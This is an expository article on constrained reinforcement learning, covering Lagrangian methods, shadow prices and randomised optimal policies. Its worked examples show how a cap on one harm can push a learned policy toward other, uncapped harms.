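# How multiple safety constraints on a learned policy interact and shift its behaviour

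## Rewards, costs and constraints on a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts to score higher in future. Engineers use it on robots, video-game characters and language models. A single score rarely covers everything that matters, so they often add safety constraints, each of which caps one kind of harm. A cap seldom affects only the harm it limits, because a system that can no longer earn its score in the old way tends to switch to another, which may increase or reduce other harms. When there are several caps, these shifts depend on one another. The vocabulary for these effects comes from constrained reinforcement learning, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* remains the usual reference.

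A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes, called the state, to what it does. For each state, the policy gives every available action a probability, so its choice can be random. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat turns the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many episodes of trial and error, it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

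The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards at a discount. Since chance enters both through the policy and through the environment, training aims at the expected return, the average over all the episodes a policy might produce:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

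### The constrained problem

Suppose the thermostat's owner also wants to save energy. A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that measures one kind of unwanted behaviour. Here it could be 1 for each step with the heater on and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the largest cost that the constraint allows, such as having the heater on for 40% of steps.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem in which a policy maximises reward while each expected cost stays within its threshold. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) With costs $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and thresholds $d_1, \dots, d_K$, the problem reads:

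$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the same expected sum as before with the cost $C_k$ in place of the reward. A policy that meets every threshold is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. An infeasible policy is out of the running no matter how much it earns.

Thresholds can be hard to choose when a cost has arbitrary units, because a designer may have no idea whether 25 is a lot. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) mention earlier researchers who first trained a policy without constraints to learn the cost's usual range. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by using only costs that equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. The average cost is then how often the behaviour happens,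 so a threshold of 0.01 means one step in a hundred.

A CMDP limits the average cost, so a policy can meet a threshold of one unit per episode by causing a hundred units in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) compares seven formulations, including stricter ones that require the total cost of every episode, or the cost at every step, to stay under the limit with probability one. It describes the average version as among the most popular, mainly because expected costs add up just as expected rewards do and the same mathematics applies to both.

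### Fixed penalties

Many engineers use a fixed penalty instead of a constraint. They choose a weight before training, subtract that weight times the cost from the reward, and train as usual on the result. The weight sets how much reward is worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost, but not how much cost the trained policy will cause. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, base much of their case against fixed penalties on this distinction.

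*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of penalty weight can matter. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe region smaller than that circle. With a penalty weight of 1, training produced policies that maximised reward but incurred massive costs. With a weight of 5, it produced policies that kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. There may well be a good weight between the two, but an engineer can't determine it from the task itself.

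Adding requirements makes good weights much harder to find. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the reward's scale to ten times it. With only the marker requirement, many of the seven runs gave good policies. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of 49 runs gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task properly. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. These results suggest that the range of good weights shrinks quickly as requirements accumulate, although good weights for all three may still exist, since the grid was coarse and each run had a fixed training budget.

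The best penalty weight may change during training. In the experiments in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks in which the policy earned more reward needed a larger penalty weight to keep costs within bounds. Reward also rises as a policy improves, so a weight that suits the end of training may be too large at the start, when it could lead the policy to avoid costs and ignore the task.

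Some problems also have no correct penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$, for $x$ between $0$ and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For every $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For every $c$ above 1, it is at $0$, where $\sin x$ is well within the limit but $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. No value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$. Convex problems (roughly, those whose trade-off curve has no dents) do have a correct weight, but finding it generally requires solving the constrained problem.

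Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no natural threshold, where the problem doesn't justify a sharp cutoff. They object to using penalties for firm requirements. An engineer who lowers a penalty weight relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change of threshold.

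### Letting the weight adjust

The standard way to solve a CMDP keeps the penalty and lets its weight move until the policy meets the threshold. The weight is then called a multiplier: a price per unit of cost that enforces the constraint. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's name attaches to the function that combines the reward with the priced costs, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

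The goal is to find the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ when the multipliers $\lambda_k$ are chosen to minimise it. If a policy exceeds some threshold, the bracket for that cost is positive, and raising its multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without limit. If a policy respects every threshold, no bracket is positive, so the minimising multipliers subtract nothing and $\mathcal{L}$ equals the expected return. The policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ under these multipliers is therefore the best feasible policy, which solves the CMDP.

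In practice, training alternates between two steps. The policy improves for a while on the penalised reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, by any ordinary reinforcement-learning method. Then each multiplier moves in proportion to how far its cost lies from its threshold:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds its threshold, falls when the cost is below it, and never drops below zero, since a negative price would reward the harm. Take the thermostat with its limit of 0.4, a step size of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 0. If the heater runs 60% of the time, the multiplier goes up to 0.1. If heating then drops to 50%, still too much, it goes up again to 0.15. If heating next falls to 34%, the multiplier eases back to 0.12. A fixed penalty is the special case in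 which $\eta$ is zero and the weight never moves.

The step size must also be chosen, but its exact value matters less. A poor step size makes progress slow or unsteady, but it doesn't change the target as a poor penalty weight does. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried the same twenty values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to 70%, but none of the weights did. The fourteen smallest weights left it near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep might find a weight that works.

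Any guarantee the method offers covers only the end of training. During training, the multiplier responds only after a violation has begun, and it carries the sum of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken this to integral control in engineering, which tends to overshoot and oscillate. They damp it with terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. In the circle experiment, Achiam and colleagues saw costs spike under the plain update. The policy stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier very high kept simpler simulated agents within the limit, but substantially reduced their reward.

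Even the right multipliers may not determine the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that moves between a base and two regions, and has to pass through the base to get from one region to the other. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places. Now suppose the system is trained on a single reward, which is 1 per step at the base and a fixed multiplier per step in either region. If the multiplier is below 1, the best policy returns to the base immediately after each visit and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If the multiplier is above 1, the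 best policy enters one region and stays there. At exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so maximising the reward may not produce the policy that meets the requirements. The paper's solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training and feed them to the policy as part of its state, so that the behaviour meets the requirements over time. The example also illustrates a general property of CMDPs, which is that the best policy may have to randomise its actions, whereas without constraints there is always a best policy that is deterministic.

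### When a constraint binds

A constraint changes the best policy only if it binds, meaning that the best policy meets it exactly and loosening it would raise the reward. In a mild spring, the thermostat may keep the room comfortable with the heater on 20% of the time, so a limit of 40% has no effect. In a cold January, the same limit binds because the best policy under it runs the heater exactly 40% of the time and would do better with 45%. A binding constraint can also change behaviour that it does not mention.

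*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy that would be best without the constraint violates it, then the best policy that satisfies the constraint has a cost exactly at the threshold. If a policy's cost is below the threshold, the unconstrained best policy can replace it in a small fraction of episodes. This raises the reward, because the unconstrained policy has a higher reward, and it also raises the cost, but if the fraction is small enough the total stays within the threshold. The original policy was therefore not the best one. The proof covers all possible policies, and a neural network that can represent only some of them may end up below the threshold.

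The multiplier shows whether the constraint binds. If the cost stays below its threshold, the update lowers the multiplier until it reaches zero. If the constraint binds, the multiplier at the optimum equals the reward gained per unit increase in the threshold. For example, at a multiplier of 3, raising the threshold by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the best attainable return.

### Language models, and a small example

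Lambert describes how the same scheme applies to language models with a few changes. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the score comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. The response does not determine the next prompt, so an episode usually lasts a single step. There is then no later reward to discount, and the expected return is the average score. Other models can score harms in the same way, and those scores serve as the costs.

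One-step problems are small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a system receives a stream of tasks and can do each in one of three ways.

| Option | Reward per task | Harm 1 | Harm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A policy here consists of three probabilities, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, that add up to 1. Its expected reward is $10p_A + 8p_B + 4p_C$, its expected harm 1 is $p_A$, and its expected harm 2 is $p_B$. With no constraint, the policy always picks A, which earns 10 per task and causes one unit of harm 1 and no harm 2.

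## How a binding constraint moves behaviour to other quantities

Suppose an engineer caps expected harm 1 at 0.2 in the example with options A, B and C. A policy that always picks A now breaks the limit, since its expected harm 1 is 1. The limit allows A for at most 20% of tasks. Neither B nor C causes harm 1, and B earns 8 per task while C earns 4, so the best policy uses B for the other 80%. It earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 per task. Harm 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.2, as the engineer intended, but harm 2 has risen from 0 to 0.8, so their total is still 1.

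The policy could have switched to C, which would have removed the harm instead of moving it, at a reward of 5.2. Nothing in the problem favours that. A harm without a cap has a price of zero, so any advantage in reward outweighs it. If B earned 4.01 per task, barely more than C, the best policy would still use B for 80% of tasks, and it would cause 0.8 units of harm 2 for an extra 0.008 units of reward. (Training that also penalises departure from a reference policy makes switches like this more gradual.)

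Adding the two harms assumes that a unit of each is equally bad. If a unit of harm 2 is only a tenth as bad as a unit of harm 1, the cap cuts the weighted total from 1 to 0.28. If it is ten times as bad, the cap raises the total from 1 to 8.2. A single cap on the weighted total would rule out the bad exchange, but the engineer would have to know about harm 2 and be able to weigh it against harm 1.

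### The price of a cap

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the policy move a tenth of its tasks from B back to A. Each of those tasks would earn 2 more, so the reward would rise from 8.4 to 8.6. The multiplier is the gain per unit of loosening, which is 2 here. Economists call it a shadow price because it measures what a little more of a limited quantity is worth, even though nobody sells that quantity.

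The prices also show which options the best policy uses. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the prices of the two harms, and let an option's net reward $n_i$ be its reward minus its harms at those prices. Let $v$ be the highest net reward among the options. A feasible policy is optimal if there are prices of zero or more for which

$$\lambda_k\left(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\right) = 0 \ \text{ for every cap } k, \qquad p_i\,(v - n_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every option } i$$

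Textbooks call these conditions complementary slackness. For each cap, either the policy meets it exactly or the cap's Lagrange multiplier is zero. The policy uses an option only if no other option has a higher net reward.

These conditions are enough to solve the example by hand. With harm 1 capped, the policy uses both A and B, so their net rewards must be equal. That gives $10 - \lambda_1 = 8$, so $\lambda_1 = 2$. C has a net reward of 4, below the 8 that A and B share, so the policy never uses it.

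In general, the Lagrange multiplier on a cap is the least reward the policy can lose per unit of harm avoided by switching to another available behaviour. It measures how well the alternatives earn reward, but not what else they do. A low multiplier may mean that the policy has found a harmless substitute, or a harmful one that earns nearly as much reward.

### Capping the second harm

The engineer now notices harm 2 and caps it at 0.2 as well. On its own, this cap would change nothing, because a policy free to use A for every task causes no harm 2. It binds only because the cap on harm 1 has pushed tasks towards B. Under both caps, the policy can use A for 20% of tasks and B for another 20%, and must use C for the remaining 60%. The reward drops to 2 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 6.0.

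The policy uses all three options, so they must have the same net reward. C causes neither harm, so its net reward is 4 whatever the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For A and B to match it, $\lambda_1$ must be 6 and $\lambda_2$ must be 4.

| Caps | A | B | C | Reward | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Price of harm 1 | Price of harm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
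| Harm 2 at 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Harm 1 at 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | – |
| Both at 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 4 |

The multiplier for harm 1 triples between the last two rows, although its threshold is the same and the policy uses A equally often in both. The cause is the cap on harm 2. While B was open, a task that could not go to A went to B and lost 2 units of reward, but once the cap fills B, the task goes to C and loses 6. An engineer who saw the multiplier for harm 1 triple during training might look for the cause in harm 1 and miss the cap on harm 2.

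The price also changes in a jump. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the best attainable reward is

$$V(d_1, d_2) = \begin{cases} 8 + 2d_1 & \text{if } d_1 + d_2 \ge 1 \\ 4 + 6d_1 + 4d_2 & \text{if } d_1 + d_2 \le 1 \end{cases}$$

If the threshold for harm 1 stays at 0.2 while the threshold for harm 2 falls from 1, nothing changes until the second threshold reaches 0.8, the amount of harm 2 that B causes. Just below 0.8, the multiplier for harm 1 rises from 2 to 6 and the multiplier for harm 2 rises from 0 to 4. A multiplier therefore predicts the effect of a small change in a threshold, but can be badly wrong for a large one. An engineer who read the multiplier of 2 as a general measure of how much reward safety takes away would greatly underestimate the reward lost to further limits.

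When both caps bind, tightening the limit on harm 1 moves tasks from A to C and no longer raises harm 2. C is harmless in the example, but if it caused a third harm that nobody measured, that harm would rise instead.

### Substitutes and complements

The cross-effect of a cap on an unconstrained cost is the change in that cost per unit of tightening. For the cap on cost $k$ and an unconstrained cost $j$, it is

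$$\chi_{jk} = -\frac{\partial J_{C_j}}{\partial d_k}$$

where $J_{C_j}$ is the cost under the best policy, and the minus sign is there because tightening a cap lowers its threshold. When the engineer caps harm 1 alone, harm 2 equals $1 - d_1$, so the cross-effect is +1. Every unit of harm 1 that the cap removes comes back as a unit of harm 2. Harms with a positive cross-effect are substitutes, and the increase in the uncapped one is displacement.

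The cross-effect can also be negative. Suppose the three rewards stay the same, but A causes 1 unit of harm 1 and 0.5 units of harm 2, and B causes neither. Without a cap, the policy always picks A, and harm 2 is 0.5. A cap of 0.2 on harm 1 again makes the policy pick A 20% of the time and B 80%, so harm 2 falls to 0.1. The cross-effect is −0.5, and the harms are complements. Adding a cap of 0.2 on harm 2 would have no effect because harm 2 is already below it, and the Lagrange multiplier on the harm 1 cap would stay at 2.

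In both versions the reward is 8.4, harm 1 is 0.2 and the multiplier is 2. An engineer therefore has to measure harm 2 to find out whether the cap has raised it from 0 to 0.8 or cut it from 0.5 to 0.1.

When a cap moves tasks from one option to another, the cross-effect has a simple form:

$$\chi_{21} = \frac{\text{harm 2 of the new option} - \text{harm 2 of the old option}}{\text{harm 1 of the old option} - \text{harm 1 of the new option}}$$

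The sign therefore depends on which option replaces the old one, and that can change with the threshold. Suppose A causes 1 unit of harm 1 and 0.5 of harm 2, B causes 0.5 and 1, and C causes neither, with the same rewards as before. Tightening the cap on harm 1 from 1 to 0.5 gradually moves every task from A to B, and harm 2 doubles from 0.5 to 1. Tightening it further to 0 gradually moves every task from B to C, and harm 2 falls to 0. A test at a threshold of 0.5 would show the cap doubling harm 2, while a test at 0.2 would show a slight reduction, from 0.5 to 0.4. It's therefore risky to call two harms substitutes or complements after testing only one threshold.

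### Tasks with many states

In most applications an action also affects which states come next. A robot that avoids one corridor has to go down another. The expected return therefore depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way, since a small change to the probabilities in one state alters how often the policy reaches the others.

The usual remedy is to describe the policy by a different set of numbers. The occupancy measure $\nu(s,a)$ is how often the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps discounted as before:

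$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these frequencies add up to 1. The average reward is now the sum of each frequency times its reward, and each average cost is a sum of the same kind. The CMDP becomes a linear programme, which means that it maximises a weighted sum of unknowns within limits that are also weighted sums:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a) R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a) C_k(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

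$$\sum_{a} \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of reaching $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The equations in the lower line express conservation of flow, which means that the time the system spends in a state has to match how often it starts there or arrives from somewhere else.

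The change of unknowns gives an equivalent problem. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of course notes, proves that the frequencies of any policy satisfy the flow equations, and that any frequencies that satisfy them belong to some policy. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by the total time spent in $s$ gives the probability that this policy takes $a$ there. The example with A, B and C has a single state, so its only flow equation makes the three probabilities add up to 1. With more states, shadow prices and complementary slackness still apply, but the net reward of an action also includes the value of the states it leads to.

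A cap can change which action the policy takes in a given state, as in the example, and, through the flow equations, how much time it spends in each state. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, solves a small case with an engine whose mileage is either low or high. At each step the owner keeps the engine or replaces it, and a budget allows replacement in at most 20% of steps, counted with discounting. The best policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41 and uses the whole budget. These figures imply that the engine spends about 49% of its time at high mileage. Any budget that makes replacement rarer will increase that share, and will also increase pollution if worn engines pollute more, even though the budget limits only replacement.

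The shadow price of the replacement budget is 6.09. Rawat checked this by slightly raising and lowering the budget and solving again, and the return changed at that rate.

### Why the best policy may randomise

If the owner must always take the same action at a given mileage, the best policy within the budget never replaces the engine. This deterministic policy returns 3.45, compared with 4.67 for the randomised one.

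Counting equations shows why randomising helps and how much of it a policy needs. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than equations. Without caps, there is one flow equation per state, and every state that the system visits needs at least one action with a nonzero frequency. Each state therefore has exactly one such action, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Each cap adds one equation and one unknown, the unused part of its threshold. The added equation allows one more nonzero unknown. If the cap doesn't bind, that unknown is the unused part of the threshold. If the cap binds, the unused part is zero, so a second action in some state can have a nonzero frequency.

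There is therefore always a best policy that randomises in at most as many states as there are binding caps. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) describes the case of one cap, in which the policy is deterministic except perhaps in a single state, where it mixes two actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that a problem with $M$ constraints needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would use. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the corresponding bound for undiscounted long-run averages. The extra actions can all fall in the same state. The example has only one state, so the policy uses two options there under one binding cap and three under two.

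The mixing probability depends on the measured harm, so measurement errors change what the policy does. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the uncertainty in the best return estimated from data. Noise in measurements of the capped quantity enters this formula only if the cap binds. In the example, if A's true harm is 1 but is measured as 0.8, the policy will use A for 25% of tasks, because 0.25 × 0.8 equals the cap of 0.2. The true average harm will then be 0.25. A small measurement error would have no effect if the cap did not bind.

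How much a policy randomises in one state can also depend on what happens in other states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with a left and a right state in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of harm. Staying on the right also earns 1 unit of reward, and it offsets 1 unit of harm. Staying on the left earns no reward and causes no harm. The cap requires an average harm of at most zero. If the system starts on the left half of the time, the policy can always move right, because the starts on the right offset the harm. If it starts on the left 80% of the time, the policy has to stay there with probability 0.75, even though the left state and its actions are the same. A policy tuned to one mix of starting states may therefore break its cap, or give up reward unnecessarily, when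 the mix changes.

Many organisations would rather not use a system that makes choices at random. Such a system is hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for, according to the same post, which gives the example of a website where dice decide what each customer sees. But ruling out randomness can reduce reward and increase harm. With harm 1 capped at 0.2 and a single option for every task, the best choice is B, which gives a reward of 8 and causes a full unit of harm 2. The randomised policy gives a reward of 8.4 and causes only 0.8 of harm 2, though it also causes some harm 1. With both harms capped, only C is allowed, and the reward is 4, compared with 6 for the randomised policy. Finding a deterministic policy can also be hard. The post proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

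For problems with one constraint on a long-run average, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that a round-robin policy, which follows a fixed rotation, is also optimal. In the example, a system could do every fifth task with A and the others with B, which gives the right averages without randomizing.

As with the system that moved between a base and two regions, knowing the correct multiplier doesn't produce the right mixture. When the multiplier is 2, every mixture of A and B scores the same, and a slight change favours all A or all B. During training, the multiplier may therefore hover around 2 while the policy swings between the two. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the averages over such a run still meet every requirement, and the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size.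 This guarantee doesn't cover the policy at any one moment, so an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest version could get all A, with five times the permitted harm 1, or all B, with more harm 2 than the constrained optimum causes.

### A carbon cap on a simulated factory

Rawat also solved a larger case, with 18 states and eight actions. A simulated factory decides at each step how many units to make, from zero to three, and whether to use dirty or clean energy. The state records its inventory and whether demand is low or high. Each unit sells for 10. A unit made with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while one made with clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Rawat set the carbon budget at 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit and solved the linear programme exactly. Rawat then trained policies by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates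 the long-run value of each action from experience. One set of policies learned without the cap and another with a multiplier that adjusted itself.

| Policy | Return | Emissions | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, no cap | 273.0 | 104.5 | – |
| Exact optimum, capped at 31.35 | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Learned, no cap | 257.8 | 99.1 | – |
| Learned, capped at 31.35 | 178.4 | 28.4 | 1.40 |

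The price of 1.20 agrees with the rule for the cheapest switch, since moving one unit from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, a ratio of 1.2. This switch has the same structure as the switch from A to B. Clean energy only lowers profit when there is no cap, so the best policy never uses it, but under the cap it becomes the main way to keep producing. The optimal policy then mixes the two sources at random in exactly one state, as the theory allows for one binding cap.

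The factory's problem includes only profit and carbon, which isn't enough to judge whether this outcome is good overall. If the clean source needed scarce water, for example, the cap would raise water use, and the table would not show it.

The learned policies came fairly close to the exact solution. Their multiplier rose from zero and settled at 1.40, about 17% above the correct value, and their average return was 8 below the best possible. Part of the shortfall in return comes from cutting off the simulated runs after 100 steps, which Rawat estimates removes 1 to 2% of the return. Average emissions were only 3 tons under the budget. Rawat's standard error of 3.60 over ten training runs implies that single runs typically differed from the mean by about 11 tons, so some almost certainly exceeded the budget. Q-learning also produces deterministic policies, so none of the learned policies could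 reproduce the optimum's random mixture.

### A gridworld with limits on actions

*Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Givchi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) constrains how often a policy uses each action overall, or how often it visits each state. These frequencies are weighted sums of the occupancy measure, so constraining them is similar to capping a cost, except that the paper's constraints require particular frequencies, while a cap sets only a maximum.

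The test environment is a small grid in which a system moves up, down, left or right. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The top right cell gives a reward of 1, and the cell below it gives a penalty of 1. Any action from either cell returns the system to the start in the bottom left corner.

One test allowed only the actions up and right, in equal shares. In the bottom right corner, just below the penalty cell, moving right runs into the wall, which seldom incurs the penalty but never lets the system leave for the reward. Moving up usually leads into the penalty cell, with a small chance of slipping left and getting away. The best policy under the constraint moved up, so a limit on the choice of actions alone had made it worthwhile to enter the one cell that the reward function penalised.

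In another test, Givchi and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 10, found the best policy for that harsher grid, and recorded how often this cautious policy used each of the four actions. They then put the penalty back to 1 and looked for the best policy with the same action frequencies, as an engineer might do to transfer caution from a policy known to be careful. The new policy matched all four frequencies but still behaved quite differently from the cautious one, because the lower penalty made risky routes worthwhile again.

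A policy's occupancy measure on this grid has 44 frequencies, one for each of the four actions in each of the 11 open cells. Fixing how often the policy uses each action overall sets only four sums of these frequencies, and the only other restrictions are the flow equations. This left the policy free to move left as often as the cautious one did, but in different places. The reward and penalty cells make this especially easy because every action has the same effect there, so a policy can take any actions it still needs to match the required totals without affecting the outcome.

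When Givchi and colleagues instead fixed how often the policy visited each cell, they recovered the cautious policy. The remaining differences were mostly in the reward and penalty cells, where the choice of action doesn't matter, and in the bottom right corner, which the policy rarely visits. Caution in this grid mostly means avoiding certain cells, so constraining visits captured it where constraining actions had failed.

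## When an incomplete set of limits leaves the outcome worse

A cap also lowers reward, so comparing the two harms isn't enough to judge whether it leaves the whole outcome worse than no cap. An engineer has to put reward and both harms on one scale. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the damage done by one unit of harm 1 and one unit of harm 2, measured in units of reward. The true value of a policy is then its expected reward minus $w_1$ times harm 1 and minus $w_2$ times harm 2.

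Suppose both weights are 8 in the example with options A, B and C. Without caps, the policy always picks A, and its true value is 10 − 8 = 2. Capping only harm 1 at 0.2 lowers the value to 8.4 − 1.6 − 6.4 = 0.4, while capping both harms at 0.2 raises it to 6.0 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 2.8. Economists call this the problem of second best, where correcting only one of several faults can make the total worse.

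The multiplier $\lambda_1$ and the cross-effects $\chi_{j1}$ on the uncapped harms give a general test. A small tightening of a binding cap on harm 1 improves the outcome only if

$$w_1 > \lambda_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} \chi_{j1}\, w_j$$

When only harm 1 is capped, the multiplier is 2 and the cross-effect is 1, so the cap helps only if $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$ by more than 2. When the harms are complements, the cross-effect is −0.5, so $w_1$ only has to exceed $2 - 0.5w_2$. If $w_2$ is above 4, the cap helps even if harm 1 does no damage ($w_1 = 0$).

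Training provides a value for the multiplier but not for the weights or the cross-effects. Two theoretical models, one from economics and one from computer science, concern when these neglected quantities matter enough to turn the benefit into a harm.

### Paying for some tasks and not others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

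In the model, a teacher chooses an effort $t_1$ on basic skills and an effort $t_2$ on higher-order thinking. The efforts have a personal cost $F(t_1, t_2)$ and bring the school a benefit $G(t_1, t_2)$. The school sees only a noisy measure of $t_1$, and it pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per unit of that measure. The teacher's best choice satisfies

$$F_1 = \alpha, \qquad F_2 = 0$$

where subscripts denote derivatives, so $F_1$ is the cost of a little more effort on basic skills. The teacher works on basic skills until further effort costs as much as the bonus pays. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher works on it only until further effort stops being agreeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without extra pay, and their results depend heavily on this.

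Suppose the school raises the bonus until $t_1$ goes up by one unit. For $F_2$ to stay at zero, $t_2$ has to change by $-F_{12}/F_{22}$. Since $F_{22}$ is positive, the direction of this change depends on the sign of $F_{12}$. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the usual definitions, under which two tasks are substitutes when effort on one increases the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when effort on one decreases that marginal cost. For substitutes, $F_{12}$ is positive and the bonus draws effort away from higher-order thinking. For complements, $F_{12}$ is negative and the bonus increases both efforts.

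The best bonus for the school and the teacher together is

$$\alpha = \frac{G_1 - G_2\,F_{12}/F_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(F_{11} - F_{12}^2/F_{22}\right)}$$

The numerator is the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. This difference has the same form as the test for a cap, with $F_{12}/F_{22}$ as the cross-effect. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (error variance $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (coefficient $r$).

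Suppose the measure is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from higher-order thinking. If an hour of either is worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If an hour on higher-order thinking is worth 3 instead, the best bonus is −0.5. The school should then discourage time on basic skills, even though they are valuable and perfectly measured.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to these unmeasured qualities, and the contractor cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all the effort into finishing on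 time and none into the other qualities. Under a fixed wage, the contractor still willingly works a certain number of hours and can divide them as the homeowner wishes.

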